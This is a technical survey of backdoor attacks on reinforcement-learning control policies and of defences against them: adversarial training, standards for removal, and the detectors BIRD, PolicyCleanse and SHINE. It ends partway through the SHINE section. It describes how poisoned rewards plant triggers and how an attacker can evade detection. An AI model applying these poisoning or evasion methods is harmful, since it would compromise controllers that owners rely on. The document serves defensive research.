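# Adversarial Training Against Backdoors in Learned Control Policies: Does It Remove Triggers or Only Suppress Them?

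## What a backdoored policy is and what removing the backdoor would mean

A control policy is a learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Robot controllers, game-playing programs and automated traders can all use such policies. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. A backdoored policy does its job normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its observations, and then it acts as whoever tampered with the training intended. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work on image classifiers, such as one that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a square yellow sticker on it.

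One proposed cure is adversarial training, in which the defender looks for inputs that make the policy fail and trains it to act well on them. Whether this works depends on what "cured" means, and researchers have used the word for quite different results.

### A grid with lava

LavaWorld, a small test task that Ashcraft and colleagues adapted from an existing grid game, can illustrate all the terms. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid and must reach a green square in the bottom-right. A line of lava with one gap crosses the grid. At each step the agent observes a 7-by-7 view of the squares in front of it and picks one of three actions: forward, turn left or turn right. The policy, written π, gives each action a probability for each observation.

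The agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9·t/T when it reaches the goal and zero at every other step, where t is the number of steps it used and T = 250 is the number allowed. An agent that arrives after 20 steps gets 0.928. The return is the total reward over an episode, so in this task it equals the reward on the final step.

A value function, V(s), gives a policy's expected return from state s onwards. If the policy reaches the goal from the gap in the lava nine times in ten, and collects 0.93 when it does, the gap has a value of about 0.84. Training usually also multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. In LavaWorld γ is 0.99, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.90 of its size.

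Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. The difference Q − V is the action's advantage. Many training algorithms make actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely, and an attacker exploits this.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) gave one of the earliest demonstrations of backdoored policies, on six Atari games. The attacker stamps a 3×3 patch of a single shade into the upper left corner of some training frames and picks a target action. On patched frames, the attacker replaces the game's reward with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 otherwise. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker also forces the agent to take the target action on half of the patched frames and some other action on the rest. In the weaker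 version, the attacker changes only frames and rewards. Patching 20,000 of 80 million frames (0.025%) was enough to implant the backdoor.

We can work through the arithmetic by applying those rewards to the lava grid. The agent faces lava, with the gap to its left. To keep the example to one step, we assume that the episode ends after the next action and that a reward of 0.9 for turning left stands in for the rest of a good run. The policy currently goes forward with probability 0.1 and turns left with probability 0.9.

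| | Reward, forward | Reward, left | Value of the state | Advantage, forward | Advantage, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.81 | +0.09 |
| Patch | +1 | −1 | −0.80 | +1.80 | −0.20 |

Training pushes the policy away from the lava when the patch is absent and into the lava when it is present. The network can learn both behaviors by making its action depend on the patch's nine pixels.

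It also loses no reward by doing so. If patched frames make up a share β of training, a policy that always turns left averages 0.9(1 − β) − β per decision, and one that changes its action when the patch appears averages 0.9(1 − β) + β. The difference of 2β comes entirely from patched frames. The two policies act identically on clean frames, so a buyer who tests the backdoored policy on ordinary episodes will find nothing wrong.

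The Atari results are consistent with this. *TrojDRL* (2019) reports that in Breakout, an attacked policy lost a life after 24 frames on average once the patch stayed on screen, compared with 723 for a normally trained policy. Without the patch, the averages were 660 frames for the attacked policy and 613 for the normal one, a difference well within the spread between runs.

Kiourti and colleagues turn this into three conditions: the attacked policy's clean return should be close to a normal policy's, its triggered return should be far lower, and the trigger should barely affect a normal policy. The last condition matters most to a defender because it distinguishes a backdoor from the ordinary fragility of neural networks and gives a test for a clean policy, which should react to the patch as a never-poisoned policy would. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition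 in terms of actions instead of returns. The backdoored policy's action probabilities approximate those of a clean policy on an ordinary observation, but approximate those of the attacker's target policy when the trigger is inserted into the same observation.

### When the attack is bound to succeed

The one-step example leaves out a difficulty for the attacker, because real episodes continue after the triggered step. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that fixed rewards of +c and −c can fail however large c is. In its counterexample, the target action brings a single reward of +c. The other action brings −c at once but leads to a state that gives +c at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later rewards are worth 9c, so disobeying the attacker yields 8c and obeying yields c. (The paper's proof puts the break-even point at a discount factor of one half.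 Discounting the later rewards from the first one, as here, moves it to two thirds. LavaWorld's discount factor of 0.99 is far above both.) In a second counterexample, bonuses on triggered steps make a slow route more rewarding than a fast one, so the policy performs worse on the ordinary task, which might reveal the attack.

SleeperNets gets round this by waiting until an episode is over and then rewriting its rewards. On a triggered step the new reward is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, minus the discounted value of the state that comes next. That subtraction cancels the future:

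V(triggered state) = Σ over a of π(a) · [ 1 if a is the target, else 0, − γV(next) + γV(next) ] = π(target)

The value of a triggered state is the probability that the policy takes the target action there. From this, Rathbun and colleagues derive the theorem that a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it takes the target action with probability one. They also show that a policy is optimal in clean states if and only if it is optimal in the original, untampered task. This second theorem relies on a matching correction on the step that leads into a triggered state.

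The proofs assume that triggered observations never occur naturally, that each corresponds to exactly one clean observation, that the attacker knows the value function, and that the victim's training comes close to an optimal policy. In practice, the attack estimates the value function from the finished episode. The experiments suggest that these assumptions are not very demanding. Across six tasks, including driving, robot navigation and trading, the attack succeeded 100% of the time while the policies kept at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned policy's return. TrojDRL's weaker version succeeded 57.2% of the time on a highway-merging task.

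Good clean performance gives a defender no evidence against a backdoor, since the same policy can be best for both the task and the attacker. The theorems also don't cover observations that merely resemble the trigger, where the policy's behaviour depends on how the network happened to generalise.

Inspecting the reward log can also miss a backdoor. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors through a tampered simulator that neither reads nor changes rewards. Whenever the agent ignores the trigger, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a few steps, which lowers the return. They transferred the backdoor to a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also reports attacks on a TurtleBot3, using printable triggers.

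### Kinds of trigger

A pixel patch acts through a single observation, but other triggers unfold over time. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) studies two-player contests between simulated bodies, such as sumo wrestling and races to a finish line, in which the attacker controls only the opponent. The trigger is the opponent standing still for a short while.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker first trains a policy to lose as quickly as possible. The attacker then records many games played under a simple rule, which is to play to win until the opponent pauses and to play to lose afterwards, and trains one network to imitate the recordings. The network contains an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, so the policy can keep losing after the opponent starts moving again. In a race between four-legged "ants", the victim's win rate fell from 49.9% to 23.8% when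 the opponent showed the trigger. In a game where one humanoid blocks another, it fell from 49.9% to 17.0%.

In the humanoid race, the victim's win rate dropped from 47.1% to 9.9%, but it also lost less often than before, and 69.3% of triggered games ended in a tie. The baseline comes from two normal agents playing each other, so it doesn't show how a never-poisoned policy fares against an opponent that pauses, the comparison that TrojDRL's third condition requires. Pausing should handicap the opponent if anything, so the true effect may well be larger than the table suggests. A defender has to search over what an opponent might do, since there is no patch to find. Ordinary fine-tuning only weakened the backdoor.

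Some triggers are signals that the environment can produce on its own. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) introduced the term "in-distribution trigger" for these, since they belong to the data the policy would encounter anyway. In a later variant of LavaWorld, ten lava squares are placed at random, and the trigger is five of them forming a cross. In a robot-navigation task, the trigger is two wandering blocks taking up set positions around the robot. The robot drove to the hazard instead of the goal in 98% of triggered episodes.

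With a natural trigger, the attacker doesn't have to break into the link between camera and network, and the defender can't screen out the trigger as an impossible input. But the backdoor may go off by accident, perhaps while the buyer is testing, and it can be hard to plant. With scattered lava, only 99 of 741 poisoned training runs reached 95% success on the attacker's task, whereas all 496 clean runs learned the ordinary task. In the robot task, however, 239 of 240 poisoned runs succeeded, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the particular task and pattern than on the trigger being natural.

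### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training consists of two optimisation problems, one inside the other. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set it out this way for image classifiers, and the form carries over to policies. Write J(π, δ) for the expected return of policy π under a disturbance δ, and Δ for the set of disturbances that the defender is willing to consider. The defender wants

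max over π of [ min over δ in Δ of J(π, δ) ]

Work on classifiers measures errors instead of return, so minimization and maximization swap places, which gives the problem its usual name, min-max. The disturbance can enter at different points. In the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it changes how the environment responds or what rewards it gives. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), it changes what the agent observes, which more closely matches a pixel patch. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows an adversary to act on any part of the task.

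The inner half holds the policy fixed and searches Δ for the disturbance that reduces its return the most. If the policy has a backdoor, a good search should find the trigger, because few other inputs do as much damage. The outer half holds the disturbance fixed and trains the policy to do well despite it. The search then repeats, because the changed policy has a new worst-case disturbance. Alternating like this takes a lot of computation, and earlier methods needed twice the number of training steps.

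Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for every input, but a backdoor trigger is a single pattern that works on all of them. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore makes the inner search find one perturbation, δ, to add to every image. The search maximises the error on the correct label, because the defender doesn't know which wrong label the attacker wanted. Even so, simply alternating between this search and the outer training step gave erratic results over 20 runs on image classifiers. The paper attributes this partly to the inner search rarely finding the true worst case, so that the outer step trains against the wrong perturbation.

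So the formula guarantees protection only if the trigger lies inside Δ and the search finds it. A high-contrast 3×3 patch lies outside any set that allows only faint changes to each pixel, and so does an opponent's pause, because it isn't a change to pixels.

### Four standards for a cleaned policy

Suppose a defender has run such a procedure and says the backdoor is gone. That could mean any of the following, and each standard includes the ones above it.

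1. **Restored trigger.** The policy no longer misbehaves when it meets the trigger that the defender reconstructed.
2. **True trigger.** It no longer misbehaves when it meets the trigger that the attacker chose.
3. **Similar triggers.** It also behaves properly on variants, such as the patch a few pixels further along or in another shade, or a slightly shorter pause.
4. **Retraining.** Bringing the bad behaviour back takes as much poisoned training as planting it in a never-poisoned policy would.

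This report counts a defence as having removed the backdoor only if the policy meets all four conditions. If the policy has been tested only with the restored trigger, the true trigger or similar triggers, the result supports only a claim of suppression. The policy may be clean, but these tests can't show that.

The restored-trigger standard is the only one of the four that a defender in the field can check without knowing or guessing more about the attack. But it is weak, because the pattern the defender found and erased may not be the one the attacker uses. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a defence for document-retrieval models that planted a substitute backdoor and completely unlearned it, while the original backdoor survived.

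Researchers can test the true trigger because they planted it themselves. They should compare the backdoored policy's score with that of a never-poisoned policy, which need not be zero. On the scattered-lava task, never-poisoned policies scored 23% to 25% on the triggered test, probably because the scoring gave credit for episodes in which the agent never had the cross in view. A defence that brought a backdoored policy down to 25% on that task would have made it as good as a never-poisoned policy by this measure.

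One reason to test similar triggers is that an attacker can unintentionally train a policy to respond to them. Ashcraft and colleagues built a memory task in which the trigger is a particular sequence of wall colours, and found that their poisoned agents often misbehaved when the colours were only close to that sequence. They had to add training episodes with near-miss patterns to make the backdoor more precise. If an attacker skips that step, the policy responds to a range of similar patterns, and it seems quite possible for a defence to remove the response to the exact trigger but miss the patterns least like it. Zeng and colleagues' stated goal for classifiers, that f(x + δ) should equal f(x), comes close to requiring that similar triggers also have no effect, if it holds for every δ up to a given size.

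But never-poisoned networks have weak spots too. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to reactivate backdoors in cleaned image classifiers by adding small perturbations. The first version of their method also fooled never-poisoned classifiers, so they had to penalise perturbations that worked on a stand-in for a clean model. Without a control of that kind, a failure near the trigger could be a remnant of the backdoor or an ordinary adversarial example.

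The retraining standard also comes from Min and colleagues. They reason that if a cleaned model relearns the behaviour from a handful of poisoned examples, and a never-poisoned model given the same examples does not learn it, then some of the link between the trigger and the behaviour must still be in the weights. Most of the defences they tried on image classifiers failed this test. Fine-tuning on the real trigger with correct labels passed it, so removal is at least possible when the defender knows the exact trigger. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that read both images and text.

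Comparing one cleaned control policy with one fresh policy would prove very little, so the comparison will take many runs. Enough poisoned training will put a backdoor into almost any policy, so the relevant measure is how much training that takes, which varies a lot by chance. In plain LavaWorld, only 242 of 450 poisoned runs reached 95% success on the attacker's task.

An owner who freezes a controller's weights and never trains it again could reasonably settle for a weaker standard that covers only the true trigger and its neighbours. But the owner usually doesn't know the true trigger, and Min and colleagues used what the defences had left behind to create input perturbations that revived the backdoor without changing the weights. A policy that relearns the backdoor suspiciously fast may therefore be exploitable without retraining.

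Some defences don't try to remove the backdoor. BehaviorGuard monitors a running policy's action probabilities and, when they drift from their normal pattern for long enough, replaces the policy's action with a reference action. Yu and colleagues accurately describe this as suppressing backdoor behaviour. The policy's weights don't change, so the backdoor still works in full when someone runs the policy without the guard.

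## Choosing what to train against: small perturbations or triggers

In the min-max formula, the defender chooses Δ, the set of disturbances to train against. Researchers have built several methods for training robust policies, almost all with a Δ that represents sensor noise, faint tampering or physical knocks. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether these methods also work against backdoor triggers. The nearest evidence comes from image classifiers, where the outcome depended heavily on how the training disturbances could affect the trigger.

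### Penalising changes of action

The obvious approach, disturbing the agent's observations while it learns, can ruin the policy. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and attacked half of the training steps. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the resulting policy averaged a reward of 174 with no attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. It also did worse than the ordinarily trained policy under attack.

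Their alternative starts from a model of the problem in which an adversary shows the agent an observation ŝ from a set B(s) of observations close to the true state s. The world itself stays as it was. They prove that the worst loss of value is at most

α · max over s and ŝ of D(π(s), π(ŝ)), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

Here R is the reward on a single step, and D is the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. So a policy that barely changes its actions under disturbance can't lose much reward.

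The guarantee is very loose, though. In LavaWorld, with a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is about 19,800. A LavaWorld policy can't lose more than 1 anyway, so the theorem only helps if D stays below about 0.00005, and its main use is to justify a penalty.

SA-PPO adds that penalty to PPO's ordinary objective. (SA stands for "state-adversarial".) For each state that the agent visits, the algorithm searches B(s) for the observation that changes the action most, and then penalises the change. If the policy outputs an average action μ(s) with variance σ² in every dimension, the penalty is

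½ · sum over visited s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖² / σ² ]

Plain gradient ascent can't start the search from ŝ = s, because the change in action and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the gradient steps or compute an upper bound on the change and minimise that instead. SA-DQN applies the same idea to policies that choose the action with the highest Q. Its penalty grows when a disturbance gives another action a higher Q than the original choice. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, SA-PPO had an average score of 6,074 under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 884 for ordinary PPO.

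This penalty would directly penalize a backdoor if B(s) contained the trigger. It compares the action on the disturbed frame with the action on the clean frame, so the defender wouldn't need to know which action the attacker wanted.

RADIAL, from Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, avoids searching for individual bad observations. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on each action's Q over every disturbance in the set. For each alternative action y to the chosen action a, the version for Q-learning adds the penalty

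d · max(0, upper Q(y) − lower Q(a) + d/2), where d = max(0, Q(a) − Q(y))

Suppose "up" has a Q of 10, "down" has a Q of 6, and the disturbance can move each by up to 3. It could then raise "down" to 9 and lower "up" to 7, so the penalty is 4 × (9 − 7 + 2) = 16. If the disturbance can move each Q by only 1, the penalty is 4 × max(0, 7 − 9 + 2) = 0. Because the penalty is multiplied by d, here 4, confusing two actions with nearly equal Qs adds little to it. Oikarinen and colleagues trained their Atari policies against changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range in every pixel.

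### Training against a learned attacker

Both of these penalties are computed one step at a time, but an attacker can plan ahead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, point out that once the policy is fixed, finding its worst disturbance is a reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker's action is the change it makes to the observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The attacker only has to run the policy, so it doesn't need access to the network's gradients.

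Their training method, ATLA, alternates between training this attacker and training the agent. On Ant, a four-legged robot, a learned attacker reduced an ordinary policy's average reward from 5,687 to −872 because the robot moved the wrong way. The best earlier attack had reduced the reward to 268. A policy that combined ATLA, a memory of past observations and the SA penalty averaged 3,765 under the strongest attack they tested.

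A stronger attack soon lowered that figure. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) split the attacker in two. A "director" learns which way to push the policy's action, and an "actor" computes the change in observation that pushes it that way. This shrinks the learning problem, since an Atari game has at most 18 actions but thousands of pixels. With the same limit on the size of the disturbance, the new attack cut the robust Ant policy's reward to 220. Training against the new attacker, a method called PA-ATLA, raised it to 2,986.

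So even a trigger that lies inside Δ may escape a weak search. A starker example comes from the Atari game Pong, where Sun and colleagues allowed changes of 0.0002 of the brightness range, about a twentieth of one grey level. Against the earlier learned attacker, an ordinary policy still won by 20 points out of a possible 21, but against theirs it lost by 21. A defender who had only the earlier attacker would have thought the policy safe.

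These attackers may also make a different change at every step, and ordinary policies are so fragile that an attacker can do enormous damage without producing anything close to a planted trigger. Training against them could therefore correct ordinary weaknesses instead of the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues' search for a single pattern is closer to what a defender against backdoors needs.

### Training against physical forces

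*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains a second policy to push the robot's body while the first tries to do its task, and leaves the observations unchanged. The second policy pushes Hopper on its foot and Walker2D, a two-legged robot, on both feet. Training alternates between the two policies, whose rewards sum to zero. Here the size of Δ is the strength of the push. With no force this is ordinary training, and with too much force the robot can't do the task at all.

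The purpose is to prepare a policy for a world that differs from its simulator, for example in friction or mass. Recent work has the same purpose. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternating training to small aircraft. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) tries to fix an instability in RARL, in which the opponent learns faster than the policy and pushes too hard. It tests the resulting controllers against forces and against errors in the robot's mass.

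A push can't add a patch to a camera image, but it might set off a backdoor whose trigger is an unusual joint speed or posture. RARL's general form could also suit the backdoors that Wang and colleagues planted in two-player games, if the adversary controlled the other player's moves instead of an external force. Δ would then include standing still, but the adversary would still have to happen to pause for long enough, and pausing would probably look like a losing move until the backdoor went off.

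### A nine-pixel patch and a bound of 1/255

Atari policies commonly receive frames of 84 by 84 pixels (7,056 in total). Kiourti and colleagues' 3×3 patch alters nine of them, about 0.13%. RADIAL's bound of 1/255 lets every pixel change, but only by one grey level out of 255. A white patch on a black corner changes each of its nine pixels by 255 levels. Even a patch ten levels lighter than its background changes each pixel by ten times the bound.

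Yet the bound allows a larger total change than the white patch makes. Changing all 7,056 pixels by one grey level adds up to about 27.7 times the full range of a single pixel, three times the patch's total. The disturbance is still faint because it is spread over the whole frame instead of concentrated in one area like the patch.

Suppose that, in a simplified backdoor, one unit in the network adds up the nine corner pixels, each scaled from 0 for black to 1 for white, and switches the policy to the attacker's action when the sum passes 4.5. The white patch brings the sum to 9. On a black corner, the largest disturbance that RADIAL trains against brings it to only 9/255, or about 0.035. The unit therefore stays off throughout training, and the penalty creates no pressure to change it.

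A larger bound doesn't solve the problem. At 5/255, the largest bound Oikarinen and colleagues tested on their Atari policies, the sum reaches only 0.18. To reach 4.5, the adversary must be able to change each pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any frame a uniform grey and leave the policy nothing to act on.

In real networks, though, training inside a small bound can change behaviour outside it. RADIAL's policy for the game RoadRunner, trained at 1/255, averaged 44,445 points under attack at that level and 23,820 at 5/255, where an ordinary policy of the same type scored zero. The arithmetic therefore rules out a guarantee, but we can't tell from it whether robust training would weaken a patch backdoor in practice. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that RADIAL addresses only norm-bounded disturbances, meaning those with a cap on their numerical size.

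### Conflicting results from image classifiers

Three studies of adversarial training against backdoors in image classifiers had quite different results. Weng and colleagues (2020) found that it strengthened backdoors because the networks memorised the trigger more firmly. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) found that it almost eliminated them. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found both effects by varying the perturbation used in training.

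The table compares some of the tests. Gao and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and Manoj and Blum used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Study | Trigger | Share of data poisoned | Disturbance in training | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3×3 checkerboard, correct labels | 0.5% | Up to 12/255 per pixel | 100% | About 80% |
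| Gao and colleagues | 3×3 checkerboard, correct labels | 0.5% | Up to 16/255 per pixel | Near 0% | About 70% |
| Gao and colleagues | 3×3 checkerboard, correct labels | 0.5% | Pixels moved to new positions | About 3% | About 84% |
| Gao and colleagues | Cartoon blended over the whole image, wrong labels | 5% | Up to 4/255 per pixel | About 5% | About 87% |
| Manoj and Blum | Faint X in the corner, wrong labels | 5% to 30% | Up to 0.3 of the range (about 77/255) | At most 5% | 94% to 97% |

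After ordinary training on the same poisoned digits, Manoj and Blum's backdoor succeeded every time. The table gives their results for one target digit. Across all ten, the highest success rate after adversarial training was 6%.

Unlike the other triggers, their X lies inside the bound. With 5%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the training data poisoned, the adversarially trained network got 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% of its training examples wrong. Those figures are close to the poisoned share plus the 2% that it got wrong on clean data, so the network seems not to have learned the poisoned examples. This makes sense because the search can erase the X. If a 7 has an X in the corner and the false label 0, erasing the X leaves an ordinary 7 with the wrong label, which the network can't fit without misreading other 7s.

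Gao and colleagues' search couldn't erase a checkerboard at 12/255. The attacker in that test had also stamped the pattern only on images that already belonged to the target class, so the poisoned images had correct labels. The backdoor may have survived because adversarial training makes faint visual cues unreliable, since the search keeps altering them, while the checkerboard still predicts the class perfectly. The network would then rely more on the checkerboard, which would fit what Weng and colleagues found and the rise in attack success that Gao and colleagues saw as they raised the budget towards 12/255. The collapse at 16/255 is harder to explain, because a change of that size is still far too small to erase a checkerboard.

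Moving pixels worked much better on the patch, probably because it breaks up the pattern, but it did poorly against the blended cartoon, which small changes in brightness defeated easily. Searching for the worst movement also mattered. When Gao and colleagues moved pixels at random instead, the checkerboard still succeeded 45% of the time at about the same clean accuracy.

Since a defender usually won't know the trigger, the researchers combined the two disturbances. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination cut average attack success from 97% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, one blended trigger still succeeded 23% of the time. The attack success rates all measure the attacker's own trigger, so by the standards set out earlier they could support a claim of suppression but not of removal.

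### What carries over to control policies

No published work seems to have tested SA-PPO, SA-DQN, ATLA, PA-ATLA, RADIAL or RARL on a backdoored control policy. Sun and colleagues study attacks that disturb the observations of a finished policy, and treat poisoning, which tampers with training, as a separate problem. The classifier results are the best available guide, but there are several reasons to be careful with them.

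Manoj and Blum, and Gao and colleagues, both trained new networks on poisoned data, so their defences had to stop a backdoor from forming. Someone who has bought a backdoored policy needs to remove one that already exists. Retraining in a trustworthy simulator gives this owner an advantage because it adds no new poison, but the existing link between trigger and action may well survive if the disturbances never activate it.

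If the training is still poisoned, the SA penalty could backfire. It pulls the policy's actions on neighbouring observations towards its action on the frame the agent received. When that frame contains the patch and the policy has learned the attacker's action, the penalty spreads that action to similar frames. This follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Manoj and Blum suggest treating high error in adversarial training as a sign of poisoning, because the error rose with the share of poisoned data. Kiourti and colleagues needed far less poison, patching only 0.025% of frames. If the error rose only by that share, the change would be far too small to notice, because Manoj and Blum's own estimates had a margin of about two percentage points. Reinforcement learning also has no fixed set of correct labels to count errors against.

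Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, give a more basic reason to doubt training against small perturbations. A backdoor trigger can be plainly visible as long as a person would still recognise the object, so it can involve much larger changes than robust training usually covers. They also found 315 trigger-like weaknesses in 56 models that nobody had poisoned. In one case, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels sent 94% of test images to a single class. Retraining the models against these kinds of trigger removed the weaknesses they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

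This favours putting triggers themselves into Δ. A defender could almost list all the simplest patches. A single-shade 3×3 square fits into an 84×84 frame in 82 × 82 = 6,724 positions, and with 256 possible shades that makes about 1.7 million patches. But if each of the nine pixels can have its own shade, there are about 5 × 10²¹ patterns for every position, and triggers that unfold over several steps add still more. The defender therefore needs a way to narrow the search using the policy's behaviour.

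## Finding the trigger in a finished policy

A defender who can't list every possible trigger can still look for traces of a backdoor. The backdoor may have distorted the policy's estimates of future reward, made the policy fail badly when an opponent makes certain moves, or already harmed performance in some episodes. Each of the three main search methods for control policies starts from one of these traces.

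### BIRD: following the value network

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a value network alongside the policy to estimate the return from each state. When an attacker rewards the policy for obeying a trigger, the value network learns from the same false rewards, so it should predict a high return whenever the trigger appears. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses these predictions to find the trigger. The defender needs the finished policy, its value network and an environment free of the attacker, but doesn't need to know the target action.

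BIRD searches for a pattern of changes Δ, with one number per pixel, that raises the value estimate as much as possible across the states the policy visits:

max over Δ of [ average over s of Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)) − λ₁ · (sum of |Δ| over all pixels) − λ₂ · (sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels of Δ) ]

The λ₁ penalty is lower for small changes, and the λ₂ penalty is lower for solid patches than for scattered dots. A white 3×3 patch in the corner of a black frame and nine white pixels scattered over the same frame both have a total change of 9. But the patch has 6 pairs of neighbouring pixels that differ, while the scattered pixels have 36, so their λ₂ penalty is six times as large.

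BIRD samples patterns from a probability distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards those that scored well. The distribution can depend on the state, which allows for a trigger that moves. Following the value network's gradient instead could produce a pattern that inflates the value estimate without affecting the policy's actions.

A high value estimate isn't enough to convict a policy, because the search might have found a pattern that leads a clean policy to better actions. BIRD therefore runs the policy with and without Δ and compares the real returns:

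φ = (return with Δ − return without Δ) / (largest possible difference in return)

BIRD flags the policy if φ is −0.9 or lower. In LavaWorld, the largest difference is about 1. If a policy normally averages 0.93 and Δ makes it fail every time, φ is −0.93 and BIRD flags it. If the policy still reaches the goal one time in ten, φ is about −0.84 and BIRD doesn't flag it. Chen and colleagues chose this strict threshold to avoid false alarms, assuming that the policy is close to optimal without the trigger.

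BIRD was tested on sets of ten policies, five of them backdoored, and scored by F1, which counts both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On the Atari game Q\*bert it scored 0.909, so it must have caught all five backdoored policies and wrongly flagged one clean one. On You-Shall-Not-Pass, the humanoid blocking game in which Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor, it scored 0.667, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies. The evidence for BIRD is therefore much better when the trigger is a pixel patch than when it is an opponent's moves.

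Checking the return still worked clearly better than the usual test for image classifiers, which comes from Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that forces each possible output and treats an unusually small patch as a sign of a backdoor. When Chen and colleagues judged BIRD's patterns by size, the Q\*bert score fell to 0.571, even with the best threshold they could find.

### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent

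*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns the search for a trigger in two-player games into a reinforcement-learning problem. It freezes the suspect policy and trains an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect's. The defender has to be able to play against the suspect and see its rewards, but doesn't need its weights or value network.

An opponent trained this way might simply learn to play well, and losing to a strong opponent isn't a sign of a backdoor. PolicyCleanse therefore divides each game into two phases. The opponent first moves freely for N steps (10 in the humanoid games, 40 in the ant race). It then does nothing for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's rewards. A clean policy should cope easily with an idle opponent, but a triggered one keeps failing. The opponent's total reward is

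(sum over t < N of −γᵗ · R(t)) + γᴺ · B

where R(t) is the suspect's reward at step t, and B is +1000 if the suspect collapses during the idle phase and −1000 if it doesn't. The large bonus makes it worthwhile to try moves that seem bad at first. That was the difficulty with using RARL's adversary against this type of backdoor.

In the humanoid games, a collapse means falling over. In the ant race, the program first plays 500 games against an idle opponent, then looks for losses far outside the range of those games. Wang and colleagues' original trigger is an opponent that stands still, so these reference games could set off the backdoor and spoil the calibration, though a defender would probably notice a policy that can't beat a motionless opponent. Guo and colleagues gave their test policies random trigger moves instead.

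Whether the opponent finds a trigger also depends on the starting conditions, so PolicyCleanse trains many opponents, each from a different random seed. Within 2,000 rounds of training, at least 11.6% of seeds produced a trigger in the ant race and at least 36.6% did in the humanoid games. Since one success is enough to flag a policy, the method correctly classified all the test policies, 50 backdoored and 50 clean for each game. The paper reports that three seeds were enough to find every backdoor. This is hard to reconcile with the 11.6% figure, because three independent seeds at that rate would find a trigger only 31% of the time. The low figure may come from variants in which the triggered policy moved randomly or stood still, which were harder to detect.

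The moves that PolicyCleanse found resembled the attacker's in some games and differed in others, although they had similar effects on the suspect.

An attacker who knows about the method can evade it by making the triggered policy fail more slowly. Guo and colleagues built such an attack by adjusting how badly the triggered policy played until 5,000 rounds of search found nothing. The attack worked in all four games, but it reduced the backdoor's effectiveness by at least 19.6%. In three games, the policy played almost as well with the trigger as without it.

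### SHINE: working back from failures

BIRD and PolicyCleanse rely on guesses about what the attacker might do, while *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from episodes in which the attacker has already attacked. The defender needs access to the policy and recordings from an environment where the trigger sometimes appears, including some failures.

SHINE first looks for the steps that decided an episode's outcome. It fits a model that predicts the episode's total reward from its states and actions, with a weight for each step. In failed episodes, the steps with the largest weights are the most likely to contain the trigger.

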